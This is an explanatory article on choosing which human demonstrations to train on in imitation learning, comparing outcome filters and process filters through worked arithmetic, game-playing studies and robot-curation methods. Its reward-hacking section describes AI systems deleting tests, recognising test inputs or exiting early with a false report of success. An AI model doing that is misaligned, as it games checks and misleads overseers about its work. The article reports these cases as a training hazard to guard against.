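# Filtering human demonstrations by outcome or by process when training AI to imitate

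## Choosing which human behaviour an AI learns from

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recorded examples of someone doing a task, so that the system does what that person did in the same situation. Developers use it for robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily explain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Each recorded example is called a demonstration, and whoever produced it is the demonstrator.

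Demonstrators make mistakes, take shortcuts and sometimes get lucky, so a developer with many demonstrations has to decide which to train on. An outcome filter keeps a demonstration if its result was good, such as when the player won, the program passed its tests or the answer was right. A process filter keeps a demonstration if the actions or reasoning in it were sound, whatever the result. Many demonstrations pass both filters, which differ only on sound attempts that failed and unsound attempts that worked.

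### Learning by prediction

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the aim of imitation learning as approximating the behaviour of one or more proficient agents from data about what they did. In the most familiar case, the data are pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training makes the recorded actions more probable by minimising the sum of −log p(a | s) over all the recorded pairs, where p(a | s) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation s. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of recorded StarCraft II games, points out that language models learn in much the same way. For them, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next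 piece of text.

Imitation training measures how closely a model matches the recorded actions, not whether those actions were good. It assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, as the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states, but people do not. In robotics, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats it as inevitable that people will demonstrate some actions they would not want a robot to copy. If four in ten recorded people skip a safety check, the model that best fits the recordings gives skipping it a probability of 40%.

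Some researchers want chess programs to learn human mistakes as well as good moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a program called Maia on games between people on the website Lichess. They removed the look-ahead search that helps make chess programs strong, and trained the network to predict the move a person would play instead of the best move. They made one version for each of nine bands of player rating, and each version was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its band. Its successor, described in *Maia-2* (2024), gave higher probability than Maia to the moves people made, and the gain was larger for blunders than for the best moves. Bad moves were still harder to predict, since people try to avoid them and go wrong in many different ways.

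Demonstrations can also come from an AI model. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes expert demonstrations as slow and costly to collect by hand. Developers therefore often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using correct runs by a stronger model or the model's own output. The same reasoning about filtering applies to these demonstrations, but models may make different mistakes from people, so results from machine-written demonstrations are weaker evidence about human ones.

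### Sound or lucky

Writers on decision-making have long separated the quality of a decision from its result. Mauboussin, in *More Than You Know*, reprints a two-by-two matrix by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker whose cells are deserved success, bad break, dumb luck and poetic justice. Demonstrations can be sorted into the same four cells. In recordings of warehouse workers packing orders, for example, a good process means checking the shelf label against the order, and a good outcome means the right item goes out.

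| Conduct | Result | What happened | Outcome filter | Process filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | Worker checks the label; right item | Keeps | Keeps |
| Sound | Bad | Worker checks, but the label itself is wrong | Drops | Keeps |
| Unsound | Good | Worker skips the check; right item anyway | Keeps | Drops |
| Unsound | Bad | Worker skips the check; wrong item | Drops | Drops |

A lucky success is an unsound attempt with a good result. The term also covers cheating, where luck may play no part. In *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto considers it the most damaging combination of process and result, because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw, and so learn to repeat it. An outcome filter teaches a model to repeat the flaw in the same way, because it adds lucky successes to the training set and treats them the same as deserved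 ones.

In AI research, the distinction between outcome and process usually concerns supervision, the feedback that steers training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) call supervision outcome-based if it covers only the final result and process-based if it covers each step of the reasoning. They worked with reasoning traces, the written steps leading to an answer. They observe that a faulty trace is easy to remove if its answer is wrong, but much harder to remove if its answer is right.

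People use outcome filters mostly because results are usually easier to assess than processes, and more objective, as Mauboussin concedes even though he argues for more emphasis on process. A computer can compare an answer with a key, but somebody who understands the task has to decide whether a step was sound. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued for judging by process, partly because some results take decades to arrive, and a supervisor can judge whether a decision looks good before its results are known. Ought also argued that measuring results invites gaming, but acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had outperformed systems built from understandable steps.

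Filtering of either kind also discards data. Each action changes the situation that follows, so a model needs examples of the situations it will meet, including those that follow a mistake. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, keeping only top-tier human games raised the quality of the data but left less of it, and the agent generalised less well. Training on all the games first and then fine-tuning on the selected ones worked better.

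### The arithmetic of filtering

One rule governs every filter, whatever it selects for:

**share among kept examples = original share × chance that such an example is kept ÷ overall chance of being kept**

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a proportion after a selection, gives the share of careless demonstrations that remain after filtering by outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 packing recordings. In 600 the worker checks the label, and 90% of those orders go out right. In the other 400 the worker skips the check, and 75% go out right anyway. An outcome filter keeps 540 careful recordings and 300 careless ones, 840 in all. The careless share falls from 40% to 0.40 × 0.75 ÷ 0.84, or about 36%.

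Suppose a reviewer watches every recording without knowing how the order turned out, and approves 95% of the careful recordings and 10% of the careless ones. That leaves 570 careful recordings and 40 careless ones, so the careless share falls to 40 ÷ 610, or about 7%. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the results, about 67 of the 610 kept recordings end with the wrong item in the box.

| Filter | Recordings kept | Share that skip the check | Share with the wrong item |
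|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40% | 16% |
| Outcome | 840 | 36% | 0% |
| Process | 610 | 7% | 11% |
| Both | 543 | 6% | 0% |

Filtering by outcome removes every visible failure but hardly reduces the habit behind many of them, which is skipping the check. It reduces that habit only because demonstrations with the check succeed 90% of the time and those without it succeed 75% of the time. If skipping the check made no difference to the result, the filter would leave the share of careless demonstrations unchanged. Games of chance come close to this condition because a single result is such weak evidence of how well someone played.

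Filtering makes a behaviour more common in the training data if that behaviour passes more often than average. For example, an outcome filter might treat a scanner's green light as the sign of a correct order, while in 2% of the recordings the worker scans the order slip instead of the item, which always turns the light green. If 84% of all recordings pass, this trick makes up 2.4% of the kept set, and further rounds of filtering and retraining can raise that share again. A process filter would likewise spread a bad habit that happens to impress reviewers.

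The formula describes the training set. A model trained on that set may generalise from it in ways that the proportions do not predict.

### A simple relative of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that scored higher. Keeping only the successful demonstrations and retraining on them is close to this, with a score of 1 for each demonstration kept and 0 for each one dropped. Qin and Springenberg (2025) set out the connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, building on older results.

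Let q(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces a particular recording τ, and p(τ) the probability that the model in training would produce it. Let R(τ) be 1 if the filter keeps τ and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning would maximise the model's own success rate, J, which is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible recordings. The developer, however, has recordings only from the demonstrator, and so rewrites the sum in terms of q:

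J = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) ÷ q(τ)] × R(τ)

For any positive number x, it is true that x ≥ 1 + log x. Putting p(τ) ÷ q(τ) in the place of x gives

J ≥ Σ q(τ) × R(τ) × log p(τ) + a constant

where the constant does not depend on the model. Every dropped recording has R = 0 and vanishes from the sum. What remains is, up to a fixed factor, the average of log p(τ) over the kept recordings, and behaviour cloning on the kept set maximises exactly that. Training on filtered demonstrations therefore pushes up a floor under the success rate. The floor touches the true rate while the model still behaves like the demonstrator, and drops away from it as the two diverge. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving more weight to kept recordings that the improving model has become likelier to produce.

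*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1. It places STaR and ReST, two methods that train a language model on its own filtered output, in the same family. Leaving out the failures keeps such training stable, but it also means the model is not directly trained to avoid what failed.

Imitating successes can improve behaviour or make it worse. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to single actions, making an action's new probability proportional to its old probability times the chance that the desired outcome follows. They proved that, for one fixed outcome, this reweighting does at least as well as the original behaviour, and that repeating it with fresh attempts leads, under idealised conditions, to the best possible behaviour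 for that outcome. The guarantee fails when developers pool attempts at different goals and relabel each attempt with the outcome it achieved. In their two-task example, the retrained behaviour scored about 13% worse than the original.

Unlike filtering, full reinforcement learning has the system make its own attempts, so it can discover behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Many developers use both methods. *CUA-Master* (2026), a project on AI agents that operate computers, fine-tunes a model on verified runs and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards based on execution results.

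### Reward hacking and inherited mistakes

A guarantee about the measured outcome is only as reliable as the measurement. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a robot in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns to trigger a sensor without doing the job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the score is flawed, and the system maximises it through behaviour that the rules allow but the designers did not intend. In the other, the score is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the system bypass the challenge. Examples in programming include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a report of success. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) observes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real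 solution. An outcome filter has the same weakness because its check is a score. If a demonstration passed by a trick, the model learns the trick as part of the task.

An inherited mistake is an error or bad habit that a trained system has because its demonstrators had it. It can occur even when the scoring has no flaw. The warehouse workers who skip the label check are not gaming the scoring, but a model trained on them would skip it too. When a demonstrator cheats and the model copies the cheating, the result is both an inherited mistake and a case of gaming the scoring.

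A model that imitates people does not reproduce all their errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on text from simulated experts, which were neither people nor AI models. Each expert mixed true and false statements about fictional entities. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. The errors cancelled because each expert was wrong about different things, which loosely resembles the scattered blunders of chess players. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, and choosing the most probable answer then reproduces the shared error. If 60% of warehouse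 workers skipped the check, a model that always took the most common action would skip it every time.

### What a record of behaviour contains

A process filter needs a process to examine. This could be visible conduct, such as hand movements or moves in a game, or any reasoning steps the demonstrator wrote down. "Process" can also mean the thinking behind both, but nobody records that.

Visible conduct can easily misrepresent the thinking behind it. A worker may check a label out of habit while attending to something else, and a student may write a tidy derivation after copying the answer. This gap is well documented in AI models. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude from their review of the field that a written trace is only suggestive evidence of how a model reached its answer, since it may leave out the factors that decided the answer.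 They also warn that cleaned-up transcripts of successful runs tend to omit failed actions, retries and recoveries, which are part of the visible conduct and often the part a model could learn most from.

Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the goal that would explain an expert's recorded actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it as a way to learn why an expert acts instead of how. The goal is still inferred from behaviour, and most records of human behaviour offer nothing else to infer it from. The Lichess archive behind Maia, for example, holds the positions, the moves and the time each player took for more than a billion games, but doesn't record what the players were thinking.

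## Game records: copying the winners

Filtering by outcome suits games better than almost any other activity. The rules determine who won, online servers store the moves of millions of games, and nobody has to judge whether each move was good. People played the StarCraft and chess games in this section. Most of the other demonstrations came from simple programs, which researchers used to study luck and other obstacles to learning from results.

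### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with thousands of actions in about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained the program AlphaStar to play it. DeepMind started with 971,000 recorded games by human players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. A neural network learned to predict each action from what the player had seen and done so far. It also received a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings, which helped it learn many distinct styles of play.

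Vinyals and colleagues then applied the outcome filter, fine-tuning the network on 16,000 winning replays by players rated above 6,200. Its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot rose from 87% to 96% in games where both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. DeepMind (2019) put that bot at around gold level for a human player, the third lowest of seven leagues, so the gain came against a modest opponent.

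On the game's public server, the fine-tuned copy reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. That is a strong result for imitation alone, but about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning set. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. After 44 days of games between versions of itself, AlphaStar was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race it played, above 99.8% of players.

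The human games stayed important throughout. In a smaller comparison, Vinyals and colleagues measured several versions on an internal rating scale:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

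A program that tries actions at random is very unlikely to find a good strategy that takes thousands of correct steps. The replays supplied such strategies, and the penalty kept the program from losing them.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from keeping only wins, because the same step also restricted the data to much stronger players. When two players rated above 6,200 meet, the loser probably plays almost as well as the winner, so the rating threshold may have produced most of the gain. Ratings are also based on outcomes, but each one summarises many games, so one lucky win hardly changes it.

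Cheating was less of a concern than in many other tasks, since the rules of the game determine who wins and leave little room for a replay to pass the filter through a trick. AlphaStar did pick up human habits. Its controls let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it did not seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human play. The habit was welcome because they wanted a fair contest with people.

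### When a good score was luck

Suppose 100 people each play a game once. Half of them take a sure 1 point. The other half take a gamble with equal chances of winning 5 points and losing 15, which loses 5 points on average. About 25 of the gamblers win.

A developer who keeps only the players with the top score of 5 is left with those 25 winners. Every one of them gambled, so a model trained on them always gambles and averages −5. A model trained on all 100 players would average −2, so the filter has made the model worse, even though it doubled the chance of scoring 5 from 25% to 50%. A developer who filtered by process would judge each choice by its odds before the coin fell, and would drop all 50 gamblers, including the winners.

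*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind on a method closely related to outcome filtering. The method trains a model on every recording, including the low-scoring ones, with the final score attached as a label. The developer then asks for a high score, and the model takes the actions that went with high scores in the data. Decision Transformer is the best-known example of this method.

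Their gambling game had three actions, one worth a sure 1 point and two that were gambles with negative averages. The demonstrator was a program that chose at random for 100,000 steps. The best possible average was 1.0, and the trained model managed −0.02. The reason is visible in the recordings that ended with exactly 1 point. Two-thirds of them came from the safe action and one-third from a gamble worth −2.5 on average, so copying them yields

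(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

More data would not change those proportions. In a separate test on the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, Paster and colleagues increased the training data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, and the model did not improve.

They also proved that this kind of copying can reliably produce the result a developer asks for only under a certain condition. The result of a recording must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. The gambling game doesn't meet this condition, because the gamble always pays off in the high-scoring recordings. A model trained on them learns to act as though the gamble will win, even though it sometimes loses in the actual game.

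Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each recording's own score with the average score of similar recordings. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the recordings into groups. Training rewards it for groups that help predict the player's actions, and penalises it for groups that help predict how the environment will respond. This pushes it to group recordings by what the player did and to ignore how lucky the player was.
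2. A second network estimates the average score in each group.
3. The imitating model trains on the recordings with those averages as labels.

In the gambling game, the winning and losing gamblers should get the same label, one that shows a loss. ESPER scored the full 1.0.

ESPER also helped in harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the demonstrations came from a program that played close to perfectly, and half from one that stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block them. On a scale where 1 means winning every game, the model trained on raw scores averaged 0.80, and a version with a simpler network averaged 0.24. With ESPER, both versions reached 0.99. In the game 2048, where the demonstrators were a trained program and a random one, the success rate rose from 57% to 81%.

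ESPER needs to predict how the environment behaves, which is difficult in many real settings, and its results depend on how the grouping happens to turn out. The underlying idea is simpler. A developer who judges a way of playing by its average result over many attempts is much less likely to reward luck. AlphaStar's rating threshold was a sensible filter for the same reason.

### How high to set the bar

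The gambling example depends on keeping only the top score. If the developer had kept every score above zero, the set would have included all 50 cautious players and 25 gamblers, and the average score from copying them would have risen from −2 to −1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains why the threshold matters so much.

He first considers a filter whose definition of success is exactly what the developer wants. The guarantee that copying successes does no harm then applies, provided the model matches the filtered data perfectly. For a single decision, he gives the size of the gain:

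relative gain = (spread of success rates among the actions ÷ average success rate)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the demonstrators chose each action. Suppose they choose equally often between one action that succeeds 49.5% of the time and another that succeeds 50.5% of the time. The spread is 0.005 and the average is 0.5, so the relative gain is (0.005/0.5)², or one part in ten thousand. The filter raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

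The relative gain also equals a standard measure of how much the model's choices differ from the demonstrators', so a developer can estimate the gain by comparing the two, without running new trials. If the choices hardly differ, filtering has achieved little.

Many tasks have scores instead of success or failure. Russo shows that the guarantee still holds if the developer rescales the scores from 0 to 1 and keeps each recording with a probability equal to its rescaled score. In the gambling example, a score of −15 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1. This keeps about 40 of the cautious players and all 25 winning gamblers.

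| Rule | Players kept | Gamblers among them | Average result of copying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100 | 50% | −2.0 |
| Keep in proportion to score | 65 | 38% | −1.3 |
| Keep scores above 0 | 75 | 33% | −1.0 |
| Keep scores of 5 only | 25 | 100% | −5.0 |

A moderate threshold does better than the rule with the guarantee because it separates the good choice from the bad one more sharply, but a very high threshold does far worse than no filter. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options. One option reliably scored around 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 and swung between very high and very low scores. Raising the threshold improved performance until it passed the level the reliable option usually reached. Above that level, only the erratic options scored high enough to pass the filter, and performance fell below that of the original behaviour.

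Developers who filter human demonstrations by outcome should be suspicious of the best results. If a risky style of play produces both the best and the worst scores, a filter for the top 1% will favour it. Similarly, a filter for crash-free trips will keep most dangerous driving, because most risky trips end without a crash.

### When copying high scorers works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out three conditions under which a model trained on score labels will come close to the best possible play. The environment must respond to actions almost predictably, the data must contain enough recordings that reach the target score, and the developer must know which score to ask for. Under the first two conditions, and with a target that the program adjusts for points already earned,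 the model's average falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance at each step that the environment does something unexpected, α is the share of recordings that reach the target and H is the number of steps.

In a game of 10 steps, each worth up to 1 point, with a surprise once in every 1,000 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points if 10% of the recordings reach the target. If only 1% reach it, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the whole game is worth only 10. Rare successes are more likely to be lucky, so copying them can fail even when the game has only a little randomness.

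Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the demonstrators choose between two actions. One succeeds 90% of the time, but they choose it only 10% of the time. The rest of the time they choose the other, which succeeds 10% of the time (these numbers are one instance of a general formula). Each action accounts for half of the successes, because the demonstrators choose the worse one so much more often. A model trained only on those successes chooses the two equally and succeeds 50% of the time. That is much better than the demonstrators' 18%, but well below the 90% it would reach by always choosing the better action.

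Copying can fail even when the environment involves no luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simulation in which the same action in the same situation always had the same result, and placed a rewarding goal inside a ring that cost points to cross. The demonstrator was a program that wandered semi-randomly. Almost every path that reached the goal also spent time in the ring, so good total scores were extremely rare. The models trained on score labels never learned to earn a positive score. When the researchers removed the ring and gave partial credit for getting close to the goal, the same models did well.

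Another weakness of filtering by final result is that it judges each recording as a whole, so it discards good steps when the recording ends badly. If a chess player outplays an opponent for 40 moves and then loses to a blunder, a set of winning games will include none of that player's moves from the game. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine the good beginning of one recording with the good ending of another.

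Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that the simplest outcome filter, which trains on the top-scoring few per cent of recordings, needs much the same conditions, and that it also discards whatever the other recordings could have taught. They included one set of human demonstrations, 25 recordings of people doing a task with a pen in a simulator. Models trained on score labels performed well on these, which the researchers attribute to good data that left room for improvement and a scoring system that gave frequent feedback.

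### Records made for different purposes

Eysenbach and colleagues identified a problem with relabelling that is unrelated to luck. Pooling attempts at different goals and relabelling them amounts to averaging the behaviour of everyone who was in the same situation, whatever they were trying to do, and then favouring the actions that tended to produce the desired result. The second step always helps, but the averaging can do more harm than that step repairs, and repeating the process can make the behaviour worse each time.

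One test used a simple navigation task with two goals, with the system's own attempts as demonstrations. The system received one goal nine times as often as the other. It learned a nearly perfect route to the common goal and a poor one to the rare goal, because the pooled data mostly showed movement towards the common one. More data would not have helped. A correction trains a second model on the average behaviour and uses it to cancel out the effect of pooling. With this correction, the system learned good routes to both goals.

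The practical importance of this problem varies. On an existing set of five benchmark tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues made the mix of actions or goals more lopsided, the improvements were 149% and 62%. Keeping only wins by players who were all trying to win avoids the problem. It would return if a developer relabelled the lost games as good examples of something else, such as surviving for a long time.

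### A model that outplayed its teachers

Unfiltered demonstrations can sometimes produce a model that is better than any of its demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* with human chess games from Lichess. They excluded stronger players, training one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. The models learned to predict what came next in games written as plain text, without a picture of the board or an explanation of the rules. The training data included both wins and losses.

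How well the models played depended on how they chose among the moves they predicted. At a setting called temperature 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts a person would play it. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. At that setting, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

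Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, temperature 1 cannot produce this effect. If k demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, a perfect imitator behaves like their average, and so

imitator's score = (score of demonstrator 1 + … + score of demonstrator k) ÷ k

A model that averages its players' behaviour cannot perform better than the best of them. Lowering the sampling temperature makes its choice more like a vote, in which the most popular move wins. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets fewer votes than the good move, so the model plays the good move.

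Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 1,000-rated model's moves. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. This fits how weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then making one serious mistake.

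AlphaStar's imitation-trained model played far worse than its best demonstrators, so imitation does not normally produce a model that surpasses them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for their different results, but the chess models learned from very weak players, whose games left a lot of room for improvement.

### Why shared mistakes survive

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some chess position. If the other 60% split evenly across six inferior moves, with 10% choosing each, the best move is the most popular, and a model that always plays the most popular move is right every time. But if the other 60% all choose the same tempting capture, that model is wrong every time, even though the players are equally good. The model's success depends on whether the players' mistakes are independent, meaning that one player's error doesn't make another player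 more likely to make the same error.

Shared mistakes may explain why the third chess model failed to improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. A vote can remove slips but can't supply knowledge that the voters lack. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the groups with higher rating limits. This supports their explanation only indirectly. It covers mostly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely repeat, and less variety can also mean that more players found the right move.

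A group can produce useful data even when some members share a misconception, if those who know better speak up more often. Abreu and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with their simulated experts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, the trained model answered far more questions correctly than any one of them could. Chess records lack this advantage because players have to move even in positions they don't understand.

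So a developer with unfiltered human data may not need to filter out scattered errors. If the demonstrations are numerous and varied, a model that takes the most likely action can avoid these errors. Keeping only the best demonstrators might even hurt, if too few remain for their errors to cancel out. Shared errors do need a filter, and an outcome filter removes them only if they lead to worse results.

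Some errors common among weak players improve their results against each other. A beginner may set a trap that any strong opponent would punish, but that wins 60% of games against other beginners. If half of all recordings are wins, keeping only the wins makes the trap a fifth more common in the training data. The model learns the trap and will lose with it against better opponents. In chess, a process filter could easily catch this because an engine can grade each move regardless of who won, but most other human activities have no comparable way to grade each step.

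## Robot demonstrations that all succeed but are not all worth copying

People often teach a robot arm by steering it through a task while a computer records its position and movements. No program can grade those movements as reliably as a chess engine grades moves, so developers tend to judge attempts by their results and discard the failures. The remaining demonstrations all succeeded, so an outcome filter can't remove any more of them, but a robot that copies one may still fail.

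*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a spoon in a rack. Some people steer the robot's arm to pick up the spoon by the edge of its bowl. Others lift the spoon high above the rack and drop it. Both methods worked for the person in control, but a spoon held by its edge can easily slip when the robot tries the same grip alone. Even an expert reviewer might miss the problem, because the recording shows the spoon ending up in the rack.

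### How Demo-SCORE works

Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, finds unreliable demonstrations by letting the robot try out what it has learned from them:

1. Train a first model on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act at several points during that training, and record which attempts succeed. The real-robot tests used 20 or 25 attempts at each of five points.
3. Train a classifier, here a very small neural network, to tell the successful attempts from the failed ones. It looks at the robot's position at a single moment and estimates the chance that the attempt succeeded.
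4. Score each original demonstration by averaging the classifier's estimates over all its moments.
5. Drop the demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own attempts, and retrain on the rest.

If q(s) is the classifier's estimate for position s, a demonstration with T recorded positions gets the score

[q(s₁) + q(s₂) + … + q(s_T)] ÷ T

Suppose the robot usually fails when it grips the spoon by the edge. The classifier then gives low estimates to the arm positions for that grip. A human demonstration with that grip passes through the same positions, so it gets a low score even though the human succeeded.

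The classifier could also learn quirks of one batch of attempts, so Chen and colleagues train a separate classifier on each batch except the last and keep the one that best predicts the last batch. Without this check, average success on one simulated task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

### What the robot gained

That task was to place a square nut over a peg. Some of the demonstrations came from one skilled person, and the rest came from two hand-written control scripts that used different grips. The table gives average success over six mixtures of these sources.

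| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% |
| More weight on demonstrations the model fits well | 79.2% |
| All demonstrations and robot attempts, labelled by result | 87.1% |
| All demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts | 88.2% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% |

Adding the robot's successes to the training set filters the robot's own attempts by outcome. This helped less than Demo-SCORE because the unreliable demonstrations stayed in the training set. In a second simulated task, two arms fitted a peg into a socket, and scripts produced all the demonstrations. Demo-SCORE achieved a success rate above 90%, compared with 79.9% for the best alternative. Across the two tasks, Chen and colleagues report that Demo-SCORE's average gain over training on all the demonstrations was 15 to 35 percentage points.

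People supplied all the demonstrations for the real-robot tests. The tasks were racking the spoon, moving a chocolate bar between plates, picking up a marker pen beside a roll of tape and taking a strawberry from a crowded platter. With 40 to 120 demonstrations per task, Demo-SCORE raised success by 15 to 40 points, averaging almost 30. It tended to drop demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above or gripped the pen by the edge of its cap.

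Chen and colleagues had deliberately included a mix of grips in these four tasks, so the demonstrations differed in ways the filter could detect. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, used 224 demonstrations from an earlier project, more than half of them crowdsourced. The robot never completed this task when trained on all 224, but it succeeded in 20% of attempts when trained on the filtered set.

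### The learner's success as a third criterion

Demo-SCORE keeps a demonstration if the robot tends to succeed when it behaves in a similar way, rather than judging the human's result or conduct. The person who gripped the spoon by its edge may have done nothing wrong, since people can notice an object slipping and correct for it. A robot with a better gripper might copy the same demonstration successfully. Some of the scripted peg demonstrations had a similar flaw, because the arms sometimes hid the peg from the overhead camera the robot relied on.

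Luck affects this criterion less than an ordinary outcome filter because the robot tries each technique repeatedly, whereas a human success may be a single lucky attempt. It still depends on an accurate check of the robot's success. If the robot could pass that check without doing the task, demonstrations resembling its trick would score well.

The filter can also discard a sound technique because too few people demonstrated it for the robot to learn. The filter needs a first model that sometimes succeeds, or at least completes part of the task. Chen and colleagues recommend using it only for the last stage of training, since dropping demonstrations narrows the range of situations the robot has seen.

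*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) measured how much successful demonstrations can differ in value, using scripts to generate sets of 30 in simulation. When the path, grip angle and timing were consistent, the trained robot grasped the object in 87.5% of attempts. Varying only the path cut this to 10%, and varying only the grip angle or only the timing cut it to 2.5%. In chess, variety among thousands of players helped their errors cancel out, but thirty demonstrations are probably too few for a robot to learn several ways of doing the same thing.

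The same study also tested whether people could be trained to give better demonstrations. Ten novices practised with a headset that showed them a good path, grip angle and speed. They then gave new demonstrations without the headset's guidance, and robots trained on these lifted a block in 75% of attempts, up from 14% before the practice. Ten other novices practised without guidance, and their robots' success rate went from 17% to 15%. Two months later, on a new task with fruit, the guided group's robots succeeded 85% of the time and the other group's 46%. All the demonstrations in both groups had succeeded, so an outcome filter could not have distinguished the groups.

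### Spotting a bad demonstration and improving the robot

Developers often judge a filter by how well it finds defective demonstrations. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested whether a filter's success at this also predicts how well the trained robot performs. He used scripted demonstrations of a simulated arm carrying an object, and made the gripper open too early in 40% of them. He measured detection by how often a filter ranked a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so guessing would score 50%. He trained every model on 150 demonstrations.

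| Filter | Detection | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the defects | 100% | 62.7% |
| Similarity to the most similar demonstrations | 86% | 48.0% |
| Similarity to the average demonstration | 76% | 37.3% |
| None | – | 36.0% |
| Smoothness of movement | 24% | 27.3% |

The two similarity filters detected defective demonstrations almost equally well, but only one clearly improved the robot's performance. The smoothness filter usually scored the defective demonstrations higher than the others, although the resulting drop in the robot's performance was within the variation between training runs.

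Milder defects, such as a tremor, gave a different result. The best filter detected 97% by the same measure, and success rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% from clean data, though these figures varied widely between runs. Bedi suggests that shaky movements average out over many demonstrations, but a wrong action always made at the same stage does not. Scattered and shared blunders in chess differ in the same way.

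A second experiment, in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), gave a more extreme result. The robot dropped a bowl too early in 64 of 80 scripted demonstrations. A robot trained using the best detector, which scored 80%, succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, while one trained using a weaker detector, which scored 64%, succeeded in 90%.

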